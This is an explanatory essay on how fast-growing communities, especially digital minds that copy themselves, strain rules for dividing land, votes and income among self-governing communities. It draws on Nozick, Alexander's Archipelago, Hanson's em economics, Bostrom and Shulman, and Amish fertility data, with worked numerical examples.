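# Population growth, mind copying and the division of resources among self-governing communities

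## What happens to shared rules when one community grows faster than the others?

People disagree about how to live, and one old answer is to let them live separately. Each community keeps its own laws, religion and economy, and a common authority stops the communities from attacking one another. Writers about the far future have returned to this idea because it avoids choosing one way of life for everyone. Here, a community is a self-governing group with its own way of life. The settlement is the standing arrangement that divides resources and powers among the communities. The enforcer is the outside authority that upholds the settlement, in some versions a superintelligent AI.

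A settlement has to divide things such as land, energy, computing power and council seats among groups. This is fairly easy while the groups stay the same size, but it becomes hard when one grows much faster than the rest, and harder still if its members are software and can multiply by copying themselves.

### Two frameworks for many communities

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gave the idea its best-known philosophical form. Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, proposes a thought experiment in which each person can imagine a world to live in and fill it with other people, who can then stay or leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world is stable if everyone in it chooses to stay. A tyrant's world is unstable because his subjects would all prefer the same world without him. Worlds compete for members as firms compete for workers, so each person in a stable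 world receives roughly what their presence is worth to the others, unless everyone there accepts some other principle of sharing.

Nozick calls the real-world counterpart the framework. It is a wide range of communities that people may join if the members admit them and may leave when they wish. A community can be communist or puritanical internally while the framework stays libertarian. A central authority prevents communities from seizing one another's people and assets, adjudicates disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. It may not compel redistribution between communities. Nozick equates the framework with the minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else.

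Nozick wrote little about the size of communities. He expected some to split and others to gain members and imitators, and when an imagined questioner asks how large they will be, he answers that he does not know. But two of the differences he lists between the imagined worlds of his thought experiment and the real one bear on growth. The first is that "we cannot create all the people whose existence we desire". The second is that real communities impinge on one another, whereas imagined worlds affect each other only by drawing members away. Minds that run as software would remove the first difference but not the second. A community could make as many like-minded members as it had the resources to run, and all of them would need room in a world that it shares with others.

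Nozick also saw that whoever creates people can design them to suit himself. A founder could imagine slaves who want above all to be his slaves, and they would never leave. Within the thought experiment, Nozick therefore forbids founders to describe people whose wants they know will keep them in that world. He gave the real-world framework no matching rule, presumably because nobody in 1974 had the power to create people this way.

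Forty years later Scott Alexander, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, told a similar idea as a story. A wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. To keep order he sets up a united government, UniGov, with a short list of rules:

- No community may make war on another. Each contributes to a joint military that stops invaders.
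- No community may harm the others from a distance, for example by carbon emissions that warm everyone's climate.
- No community may push its media or technology on one that does not want them.
- Anyone may leave. UniGov pays for the journey and punishes any community that tries to hold a member back.
- UniGov sets strict laws on child-rearing, and every child takes a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them.
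- People who enjoy the benefits of a high-tax community and then move away to escape the bill may owe extra tax in their new home.

None of these concerns population. A community may raise two children per couple or twelve, and UniGov checks only how it brings them up and whether they are free to leave. Alexander can leave out population growth because land in his story does not run out. The children's class ends with a promise that anyone who gathers enough support will get a ship to found a new community in "hitherto uninhabited lands". Later in the essay, when he asks how much of this could work in reality, he names "a vast frontier of unsettled land" as the big advantage Archipelago has over the real world.

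While that frontier lasts, a large community can grow without taking anything from a small one, and nobody needs a rule for dividing land. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum of hopeful pictures of life after artificial general intelligence, states that futures of this type require enough space and resources, since people who leave need somewhere to go.

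The freedom to found new communities also affects how many there are. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people would leave to start another island whenever they quarrelled or faced punishment, until most communities held one or two people. It also acknowledges that a colony needs many people to feed and supply itself. Alexander's wizard, moreover, asks for a viable group before he hands over a ship. These limits weaken the objection to Archipelago as written, but it becomes stronger if each community, however small, receives a share of something scarce.

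### Members that a community can copy

Human reproduction is slow, and a child takes almost twenty years to become an adult. A digital mind runs as software and is assumed here to have interests of its own. One kind, the emulation, is produced by simulating a particular human brain. Whether an emulation would be conscious is disputed; Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful one would be. A copy is a second running instance of a digital mind, identical to the first when it starts, so it begins as an adult with the original's skills, opinions and loyalties.

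Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, given enough hardware, population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. Some of this growth might be a side effect of copying for other purposes. *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem. Such temporary copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life that runs slowly and needs little computing power.

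Any rule that gives something to each member must specify whether retired copies count and what unit to use, and a community full of copies will not want the same unit as its neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom note in a footnote that an exact copy may be a new person or another instance of the same person. Researchers also use different units to estimate the size of such populations. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concentrates on the number of individuals. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) instead asked experts how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity (the combined capacity to fare well or badly) of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans.

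### Resources, votes and support

A community that has grown may ask for more resources, such as land, energy or hardware. If the total is fixed, the other communities lose whatever it gains.

A fast-growing community may also ask for more votes. People can leave a community that treats them badly, but, as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes, nobody can leave the layer of authority that enforces the right to leave. A say in how that layer works therefore matters a lot, and neither Nozick's framework nor Alexander's settles who has it. Nozick lists the selection and control of the central authority among his unsolved problems. The LessWrong critic complains that Alexander never explains who sits in UniGov or what checks it. If a majority of all members controls the central authority, a larger population brings more power over every other rule, including the rule for dividing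 resources. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify the principle of "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of such minds.

Each person's share of a total shrinks as more people divide it, but a common fund that promises each person a set amount, such as a basic income, costs more with every new person. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require rules on digital reproduction in the short run, while for humans the need would arise only in the very long run. Shulman and Bostrom describe the claims on such transfers as "effectively insatiable" if the population keeps growing until income barely covers the cost of staying alive.

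A settlement could use population size for one of these purposes and ignore it for another, for example by dividing land equally among communities while giving every member a vote. This separation is fragile because a community with a majority can vote itself more land, and one that grows on fixed land will have more and more members who qualify for the fund.

### Three rules for sharing 120 units

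In a simple example, three communities, A, B and C, have 100 members each, and a settlement shares out 120 units of resources a year among them. At the start each community gets 40 units, or 0.4 per member. A and B stay at 100 members, while C doubles every ten years, reaching 200 members after ten years and 400 after twenty. That is growth of about 7 per cent a year, which is faster than a human community could grow through births alone but very slow for software.

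Under the per-head rule, each community's share is proportional to its current number of members. After twenty years there are 600 members, so each receives 0.2 of the 120 units. C receives 80 units, and A and B receive 20 each. Income in A and B has halved, although nobody there has done anything different. Growth has not made anyone in C richer either, since C's founding members have also lost half. The 300 newcomers receive 60 units in total, of which 20 come from A, 20 from B and 20 from C's original hundred members. Outsiders therefore supply two-thirds of the resources for growth that C chose.

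Under the per-community rule, every community gets the same share, whatever its size. A, B and C keep 40 units each, so each member of C now has 0.1 units, a quarter of what members of A and B have. C can easily fix this by dividing into four communities of 100 members, with the same laws and beliefs as before. Each of the six communities then gets 20 units, which gives the four parts of C 80 in total, the same division as under the per-head rule. Dividing into eight communities of 50 would raise C's total to 96 units. An enforcer that, like UniGov, provides a ship for every viable group would have no grounds to refuse the split.

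An inherited share is an entitlement that the settlement fixes at the start. When its holder splits, copies itself or has offspring, the successors divide the share among them and cannot increase it. C keeps 40 units whether it has 100 members or 400, and if it splits into four, each part gets 10. Growth in C does not reduce what A and B receive. The newcomers' 30 units come entirely from C's founding members, whose shares drop from 0.4 units each to 0.1. The newcomers also start at 0.1, though they had no part in the decision to grow.

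| After twenty years | A | B | C | Per member, A and B | Per member, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-head rule | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Per-community rule, C whole | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Per-community rule, C in four parts | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inherited share | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The inherited share protects A and B best, but a settlement can unintentionally undo it. In a passage about communities that start out with less, Alexander adds redistributive taxes from wealthier communities to less wealthy ones. By year twenty, C is by far the poorest of the three per member because it grew. A tax that equalized income per member would take 20 units each from A and B and give all 40 to C, leaving everyone with 0.2, as under the per-head rule. With one vote per member, C would also have half the votes after ten years and two-thirds after twenty, enough to abolish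 the inherited share if a simple majority can amend the settlement.

Nozick's ban on compelled transfers would rule out the tax, but it could leave C unable to support all its members. Suppose a member's upkeep, the resources needed to keep one mind alive or running for a year, is 0.1 units. By year twenty C has nothing to spare. If it doubles once more, it will have 800 members but upkeep for only 400, while its neighbours have four times what they need. Would the enforcer intervene? If so, who owes the newcomers their upkeep: the parents or originals who made them, C as a whole, or all three communities?

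Changing the example slightly raises other questions. If C's members can copy themselves in an afternoon, how long do A and B have before the division matters? If half of C's young people leave for A and B, does C still end up with most of the population? Can any rule respond to real changes in size without rewarding C for splitting into smaller communities? If shares are inherited, what is left for a community D that forms in year thirty? Human groups have shared money, seats and land while growing at different rates, and their experience may show which of these problems are serious. Holding C's numbers down would require an enforcer that can count and prevent births and copies. What could it offer C in return, if having many children is the point of C's way of life?

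## How quickly could copied minds use up what there is?

Community C in the example doubled every ten years. A community of digital minds could grow much faster if its members wanted to copy themselves and somebody paid for the hardware. The economist Robin Hanson was early to ask who would pay, and why. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he supposes that engineers learn to simulate individual human brains before anyone can write a human-level AI from scratch. He called these simulations "uploads", and later "ems".

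### Copying until the wage equals upkeep

Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who runs as an emulation and doesn't care whether there are more minds like hers. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with all her training but without her possessions, spouse or job. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on what it can earn.

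Let w be the yearly wage of a contract lawyer and c the yearly cost of running one emulation, including its energy and hardware. As long as w is greater than c, an emulation doing this work can support itself and have money left over. It doesn't need any savings to start, since a lender can advance the price of the hardware and collect repayments from its wages.

Each copy adds a lawyer to the market, so the wage w falls. The original has the same reason to accept each further offer to be copied, until w reaches the lowest income at which she would still agree. Other lawyers may hate the idea of copying themselves, but their refusal does not keep w up. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing emulations, enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages high, and he expects that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of a single one. Professions in which no emulation has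 any training are safe for only a little longer, until someone borrows the money to train one emulation and then copies it.

At this point the wage equals the lowest income that willing emulations accept, which may still be well above c. Hanson argues that it would keep falling because emulations that accept less make more copies, and those copies share their values, so a growing share of the population would accept low incomes. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are most likely to repay. The wage would stop falling when a lower income would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker could no longer earn even that income. Hanson expects reckless copiers to lose wealth to more careful ones, and so not to win in the long run. He expects emulations to give up whatever adds nothing to long-run output.

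Whether the workers are free makes little difference. Hanson (1998), answering a question on a mailing list, wrote that his results did not depend on machine minds being slaves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A free worker on a subsistence wage spends all of it on the same necessities that an owner would buy for a slave.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world where most emulations work most of the time and many are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. As quoted in a review on the economics site Econlib, he argues that wages would fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware, and that talent would stop earning extra because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Pay would still vary with the cost of training. Hanson says this outcome requires that enough emulations be willing to copy themselves and that they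 have not organized to avoid competing with each other.

### How many minds, and who gets the rest

Suppose that the available resources yield a fixed income of R a year and that each mind needs c a year to live. The resources can then support at most R/c minds. A population that has grown to this size is at the Malthusian limit, where income per mind equals upkeep. The limit is named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would always catch up with the food supply.

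In the three-community example, R is 120 units and c is 0.1, so the settlement has room for 1,200 members. Under the per-head rule, C's growth alone can fill it. If A and B stay at 100 members each, C has to grow from 100 to 1,000, which takes 33 years at one doubling per decade or a little over three years at one doubling per year. By then, each member of A and B also lives on 0.1 units.

In a market, the number of minds would stay below R/c because part of the income goes to the owners of hardware, energy and land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* helps explain why with a formula in which the wage is proportional to A × K^b × L^(a−1), where A is the level of technology, K the capital stock, L the number of workers, and a and b are constants between 0 and 1. Since a−1 is negative, extra workers lower the wage. If a is one half, quadrupling the number of workers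 halves the wage and doubles total output.

Copying stops when one more worker would add only c to output. Earlier workers added more, but workers are interchangeable, so each earns c and the owners keep the difference as rent. When a is one half, wages and rent each take half of total output, so the population is only half of what that output could support.

### Can growth keep ahead of copying?

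The limit R/c rises if R grows or c falls, and Hanson expects both. His 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds machine workers to a standard growth model. Output is Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L is labour by humans and machine minds together, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. While machine minds are too expensive to be worth making, human wages rise with output. Once machine minds are cheap enough, investors divide their money between them and ordinary computers until both earn the same return. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

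Hanson chose parameter values that he considered conservative, with computer prices halving every two years. Under these assumptions, machine minds raise economic growth from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent, which shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. The same values also imply that the number of machine minds doubles about every ten months, so income per mind halves every two years despite the economy's growth.

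A falling wage need not make an emulation worse off. If its hardware halves in price, it can live as well as before on half the money. Biological humans cannot cut their living costs this way, and Hanson warns that wages may fall below what a human needs to survive. One exception in the model is work that customers want a human to do. If such work keeps the exponent on human labour at 0.05 rather than zero, the economy doubles in 27 months and human wages rise with it.

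The model gives no dates. Hanson cited his own projection from past growth, with large uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. World output was still growing by only a few per cent a year in 2025. This is evidence against the projection but hardly against the model, which describes what happens once machines can do nearly every job. *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* describes still faster growth, with copying doubling the economy every year or even every month until it reaches physical limits.

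### How far expansion into space would help

Space might provide the open frontier that Alexander's Archipelago relies on, but population could outgrow it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, a LessWrong reading-group post about Bostrom's book, suggested that people could avoid the Malthusian limit by spreading through the universe faster than their numbers grew. The reply was that the volume they can reach grows at most as the cube of time, while population can grow exponentially.

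If settlers spread out from one point in all directions at a constant speed v, they occupy a sphere of volume (4/3)πv³t³ after t years. If population grows at a steady rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt), so volume per head is proportional to t³ × e^(−gt). The logarithm of this expression is 3 ln t − gt plus a constant. Its slope is 3/t − g, so volume per head grows until t = 3/g and shrinks afterward.

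| Growth of population | Room per head peaks after | Time from 10^10 to 10^50 minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year | 300 years | 9,200 years |
| Doubling every ten years | 43 years | 1,330 years |
| Doubling every year | 4.3 years | 133 years |
| Doubling every month | 4.3 months | 11 years |

Faster ships give everyone more room at any given date, but they do not delay the peak, because its date, 3/g, does not depend on the speed v. The population has always grown about twentyfold by then. After the peak, room per head falls steeply. At 1 per cent growth, in year 1,000 it is about 3 per cent of its highest value, and in year 2,000 about one eighty-thousandth.

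Even these figures are optimistic. Volume is useful only if it contains matter, and a ship travelling at the speed of light would take 4.3 years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun. If settlers use up what they find as they go, they have only the resources in a shell at the edge of the sphere. The shell grows as t², so resources per person peak earlier, at 2/g, or 200 years if the population grows at 1 per cent a year. A civilization that already fills a large region when its population starts to grow may never have a period of increasing room per person.

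The last column of the table assumes 133 doublings, the number needed to get from ten billion minds to 10^50, since 10^40 is about 2^133. In the faster cases, physical limits would stop growth long before then. If the entire output of the roughly 40,000 stars within 133 light-years of the Earth were divided among 10^50 minds, each would get less than a billionth of a billionth of a watt. Hanson's 1994 article sketches a very energy-efficient body for an emulation, seven millimetres tall, with a brain 260 times as fast as a human one, that uses about 16 watts. The Sun's whole output could power about 2.4 × 10^25 of these, a number that a population of ten billion would reach in 51 doublings.

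Better technology and access to more stars postpone this by surprisingly little. Cutting the power each mind needs by a factor of a thousand allows ten more doublings. Adding the rest of the Milky Way, counted as a hundred billion stars as bright as the Sun, allows 37. If the population doubled every year, it would need the whole galaxy 37 years after filling the Solar System. It could not spread that fast, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

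### Would copiers stop, as rich countries did?

Predictions that population growth will exhaust resources have a poor record for humans. Bostrom (2009) traces modern warnings, such as Paul Ehrlich's in 1968 and the Club of Rome's in 1972, back to Malthus's claim that the poor would have more surviving children whenever their condition improved. But the famines Ehrlich forecast for the 1970s were far smaller than he expected. As countries grew rich, their people had fewer children, and many of these countries now have too few births to replace their populations. If wealth caused this decline, it might also lead emulations to make fewer copies of themselves.

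Malthus described the past better than he predicted the future. *The Logic of the Malthusian*, a study of pre-industrial economies, argues that the average person in an agrarian economy in 1800 lived no better than remote ancestors had, and perhaps worse. It disputes Angus Maddison's estimates that income per person in western Europe more than doubled between AD 1 and 1820. Even by the study's account, the past two centuries are an exception to this pattern, and the argument about emulations depends on what caused that exception.

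Income per person rose after the Industrial Revolution partly because humans reproduce too slowly for their population to have kept up with output. According to Bostrom's book, the human population grew a thousandfold over 9,000 years, or about one doubling every 900 years. Hanson adds that economic growth may come to exceed the highest rate at which humans can reproduce, in which case income per person must rise for as long as such growth lasts. Copying removes this limit, because an emulation population can grow as fast as factories produce hardware for it.

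Parents usually pay much of the cost of raising and training their children and don't get it back. A copy needs no upbringing and can repay the loan that paid for making it. Parents who have few children because of the cost are therefore a poor guide to how many copies emulations would make.

People also have small families because they want other things from life, and this reason could survive copying. Hanson admits that it is hard to predict whether emulations would value copies of themselves more or less than people now value children. Human fertility fell on average, but some groups went on having large families. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that had nine children per family for a century. A lower average is enough to slow human population growth within a few generations. Among emulations, a few willing copiers could fill a profession, so restraint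 would have to be almost universal to keep wages up. Hanson suggests that a family of copies might decide centrally how many of its members to run, so as to control the price of their labour, but this would work only until somebody trained a competitor.

The experience of rich countries shows that wealth need not lead a population to the Malthusian limit. The reviewer at Econlib calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans, but thinks it finally applies once minds can be copied like software. This seems right unless an agreement or an enforcer limits copying.

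### Would it be bad?

Hanson does not regard the outcome as a disaster. Highly copied emulations may become poorer per copy, but he writes that this "would not be a bad thing from their point of view", because they have chosen many poorer copies over one rich one, much as parents choose children over the leisure they could have had without them. He expects most emulations to value life even when it is hard or short. He also expects total wealth to rise enough to compensate everyone who loses. He advises accepting emulations or, at worst, taxing them, rather than delaying or banning them.

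Bostrom is much less sure. He points out that the owners of emulations could adjust their workers' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever moods produced the most output. Life in such an economy might be close to paradise if joyful eagerness makes the best workers, but it could be worse than any poverty humans have known if an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes works better. Competition might later replace emulations with more efficient software that has no experiences at all, leaving nobody to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom does not claim to know which of these would happen, but he concludes that it would be very valuable if somebody could still step in and change course.

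Hanson also relies on the copier's own choice, but Bostrom and Shulman argue that consent is not a reliable safeguard when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They add that people should avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created. Hanson's comparison with parents fits the first lawyer, who weighs the prospects of one copy. It fits much less well after many rounds of lending to the most compliant candidates, when the population consents because lenders selected it for its willingness to do so.

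### Why owners who do not copy themselves can stay rich

The Econlib reviewer also complains that Hanson sidelines biological humans, whose welfare readers care about. Hanson's answer applies to humans who own assets. Low wages hurt people who live by working but leave more for the owners of hardware, energy and land. In his 1994 article, humans who hold a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, could stop working and still get richer every year. In his 2001 model, income per human rises quickly if humans keep a fixed fraction of all capital. With the values given above, such an owner's income grows sixteenfold in six years, while income per machine mind falls to an eighth of its starting level.

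This depends on the owner not making copies. An owner who makes a thousand copies and divides the estate equally among them leaves each with a thousandth of it. Bostrom makes the same point about groups, using clans that start with some property and choose their own policies on saving and reproduction. A clan that multiplies without limit reaches its own Malthusian limit. A clan gets richer per member if its population grows more slowly than its capital, whatever its neighbours do. But transferring wealth from the careful clans to the members of the fast-growing ones moves all the clans towards the limit together. The per-head rule has this effect on A and B.

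Bostrom warns that many people own nothing; even in rich Denmark and Sweden, 30 per cent of the population report negative wealth. He adds that humans might earn lower returns than machine minds that can manage their own investments, so the human share of the economy could shrink towards zero even while human wealth grew, and that everything depends on secure property. *Superintelligence 18*, the next post in the reading group, argues that humans would do quite well if they own some capital, lose little of it to theft or trickery and do not multiply too much. It judges these risks to be fairly small.

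Security over time looks like the weakest of these assumptions. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical frequency, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. Hanson thinks revolt is unlikely as long as emulations live, work and trade among everyone else. In a settlement of separate communities, emulations might not mix with others in this way, and owners in a small, rich community would depend heavily on the enforcer.

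### An equal income for everyone

The usual proposal for those who own nothing is a basic income. If a settlement divides a fund of F a year equally among N members, each receives F/N. If a human needs h a year to live, the payment is enough only while N is at most F/h.

How long a fund can pay every member at least h, the cost of human subsistence, depends on how fast members reproduce. Suppose it starts by paying everyone a hundred times h. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and the fund doesn't grow, the payment falls to h after about 460 years. If the fund also grows by 1 per cent a year, the payment never falls. If the population doubles every year and the fund doesn't grow, the payment falls to h in less than seven years. Even if the fund grew as fast as the economy in Hanson's model, the payment would fall to h after about thirteen years, because income per mind in that model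 halves every two years. This arithmetic supports Bostrom and Shulman's call for early rules on digital reproduction.

Copying would continue after the payment fell to h. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to live on much less than humans do. In their example, the energy that could keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio, a payment that barely supports a human is 120 times the upkeep of a digital mind. Each new copy would bring in far more than its upkeep, and its maker could ask for part of the surplus. The population could double almost seven more times before the payment fell to c, and by then a biological human would receive less than a hundredth of what survival requires.

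The settlement could pay only humans. One commenter on *Superintelligence 17* expected people to escape such conflicts by denying that digital minds are persons. Bostrom and Shulman reject giving a mind lower moral status merely because it runs on a computer, but they accept that minds so easy to copy may need different rules on reproduction. *Superintelligence 17* also summarizes Bostrom's alternative, in which newcomers receive their resources from their parents instead of a common pool. That would protect the fund but would not by itself protect wages, because lenders could still finance new copies against the copies' future earnings.

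## Would the fastest-growing communities take over, and does freedom to leave prevent it?

Bostrom's careful clans stay rich as long as nobody takes their wealth, however fast the others multiply. But even a small difference in growth can leave them a tiny minority.

If two communities start with equal populations, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other stays the same size, the first will be 1.02^t times as large as the second after t years. It will have two-thirds of their combined population after 35 years, 90 per cent after 111 years and 99 per cent after 232 years.

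A small start only delays this. A group that begins as one person in a thousand and grows at the same 2 per cent a year, among neighbours whose populations stay constant, makes up 99 per cent of the total population after about 580 years. If its members are software and their number doubles every year, this takes less than 17 years, or less than 27 if the group starts as one in a million.

The static community loses no members in any of these cases, but its share of the population shrinks. Whether that harms it depends on what the settlement allocates by population size.

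### What leaving does to growth

Nozick and Alexander both guarantee a right to leave, and a community cannot grow through children who go elsewhere. Let n be the number of surviving children per member (half the number per couple), and let r be the fraction of those children who stay. If nobody joins from outside, each generation is n × r times as large as the last, so the community grows only if n × r is greater than 1. If each couple has six surviving children, n is 3, and the community grows as long as fewer than two-thirds of the children leave.

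Leaving can limit a community's share of the population even while the community keeps growing, because leavers add to its neighbours' numbers. Suppose that the fast-growing community has n children per member and keeps a fraction r of them, while its neighbours have one child per member and keep them all, and that leavers adopt the neighbours' habits. If the fast-growing community has C members and everyone else numbers D, then in each generation C becomes nrC and D becomes D + n(1−r)C. If nr exceeds 1, the two populations eventually grow by the same factor, and the fast-growing community's share approaches (nr−1)/(n−1).

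| Children per member (n) | Retention below which it shrinks | Retention needed for a lasting majority | Long-run share if 85 per cent stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 92% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 85% |

If each member has three children and half of the children leave, the community grows by half in every generation, but its long-run share of the population is no more than a quarter. Freedom to leave can therefore keep a community from becoming a majority even when it doesn't stop the community from growing. It does much less to limit the demand for resources, because people who leave still need land and upkeep. Under the per-head rule, everyone's share keeps falling, whichever community the additional people live in.

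### How fast real groups have grown

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts modern technology, are the best-documented example of a fast-growing community. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates their number at 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 per cent from 2017, or about 3.2 per cent a year. Very few new members are converts. Cory Anderson, who studies Amish demography, told Penn State that he found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years.

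Anderson's data cover about 90 per cent of the Amish population. He found that women had 6.1 children on average and that about 85 per cent of children stayed Amish. If we ignore early deaths, n, the number of children per adult, is about 3.05, and multiplying it by the retention rate r gives about 2.6. Over a thirty-year generation, this is growth of 3.2 per cent a year, which matches Elizabethtown College's count. At this birth rate, the population would stop growing only if retention fell to about a third.

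If the Amish kept growing at this rate and the rest of the United States stayed at roughly 340 million people, the two populations would be equal in about 215 years. At the latest yearly increase, which was only 2.5 per cent, it would take 270 years. Growth has also varied between places. Greksa (2002) reported 2.4 per cent a year for one Ohio settlement between 1988 and 1998.

Haredi, or Ultra-Orthodox, Jews are another example, and Anderson names them among the very few American groups that kept high fertility throughout the past century. In Israel, Haredi women have on average more than six children, so their communities too could lose well over half of each generation and still grow. Bostrom notes that the Hutterites did have high defection rates but still grew because their families were extremely large.

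When members leave a group, its retention rate can rise over time. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, a repost of a news report and so a weak source, gives defection rates of under 6 per cent for more traditional Amish families and about half for the most progressive. If both kinds of family start out equally numerous and have three children per member, the traditional families make up 87 per cent of the group after three generations. Overall retention rises from 72 to 88 per cent, although neither kind of family keeps a larger share of its children than before. Anderson thinks that even fewer people have left the Amish in recent years, which fits this pattern but could have other causes.

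### Does high fertility last?

A tendency to have many children might also spread within a population without separate communities, if children inherit it. Collins and Page (2018) modelled this in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. United Nations projections assume that fertility in countries that have already moved to small families varies around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with an equation that biologists use for inherited traits. They set heritability, the fraction of the variation between people due to genes, at 0.3, in the middle of the published estimates.

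Collins and Page base their equation on the fact that the average child grows up in a larger family than the average woman has, because large families contribute more children. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as they assume, the difference is exactly one child. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility in the equation rises by 0.3 children per generation without limit. They project that by the end of the century, world fertility will be 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and the population will be 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. They caution that cultural or environmental change could make the increase faster or slower.

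The effect may be much weaker than they assume. Their equation implies that a person has 0.3 more children for each extra sibling. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found about 4 per cent more children per extra sibling, which is less than a tenth of a child for someone who would otherwise have two. *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that they also assume that, apart from the effect of heredity, fertility soon stops falling and stays near replacement level. According to other papers described in the post, it could fall far lower.

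Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues make the most direct objection in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*. They derive the n × r condition for a high-fertility type within a population and show that the type can shrink even if most children take after their mothers. In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women have 0.33. The whole population declines even though four-fifths of the high-fertility women's daughters keep their mothers' type and a quarter of the low-fertility women's daughters switch to it.

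But the decline is only about 1.3 per cent per generation, and the high-fertility type still ends up as three-quarters of the population. Arenberg and colleagues were arguing about whether humanity will grow. A group can come to outnumber its neighbours even while all their populations shrink, so the result is less reassuring for a settlement than for a forecast of world population.

Their evidence on fertility itself matters more here. The number of children women had by age 30 had fallen in all but two of the 48 mostly poorer countries they studied. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and rural or urban home, they found that it had fallen in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the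 1970s.

These are broad categories whose members share schools, employers and media with everyone else. The Amish have largely kept apart from all three, and a self-governing community could do the same, but separation does not guarantee large families. As farmland becomes scarce, Amish families move into wage work, where children bring their parents less income, so some researchers expect family size to fall.

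The review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues that has the opposite result. In that model, low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families. Whenever they stop, the descendants of those who resisted the earlier ways of life take over. Nobody has observed either process for long enough to settle the question. A century of Amish growth shows that a group can resist the general decline in fertility for several generations, but at human rates of reproduction a group needs two centuries or more to become numerically dominant.

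### Members who never want to leave

The uncertainty about human groups comes mostly from the children, who may want smaller families than their parents had or a different life. A community that copies digital minds can remove much of this uncertainty, since its copies start out as loyal as the originals. If it also chooses to copy members who have already seen the alternatives and stayed, a class like the one UniGov gives to children will change few of the copies' minds.

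Copies may still come to differ from the original as they gain experience, especially if they have worse jobs or less money, but their makers can correct for this. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that people could duplicate AI systems and reset them to an earlier state if their goals changed. A community could likewise stop copying a member whose copies tended to leave, and copy someone else instead. Retention would then approach 1, and the long-run share in the formula above would approach 100 per cent.

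*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) raises the same possibility, that states could use AI to manufacture members whose values give them no desire to leave. A ban like the one in Nozick's thought experiment would be difficult to enforce, because a community that lets its members leave and pays for their journey may satisfy every test of free movement even if nobody goes.

A community that copies its members could grow quickly even if most of the copies left. If each member makes a thousand copies and 99 per cent of those copies leave, the community still grows tenfold.

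### Who could stop selection for growth?

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) compares agents who devote some of their resources to things that people value for their own sake, such as humour, love and art, with agents who devote everything to surviving and multiplying. If the valued activities do less for reproduction than other uses of the same resources would, the second group grows faster, and its way of life gradually replaces that of the first.

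One remedy is to prevent pure multipliers from arising, but a single failure is enough to let them spread. Another is to remove the advantage of multiplying, for example by taxing those who do it and subsidizing the rest. A country that tries this alone handicaps itself against countries that do not. Bostrom concludes that, under certain conditions, only a policy coordinated worldwide could control the process. The agency carrying it out would be a singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, he acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilization.

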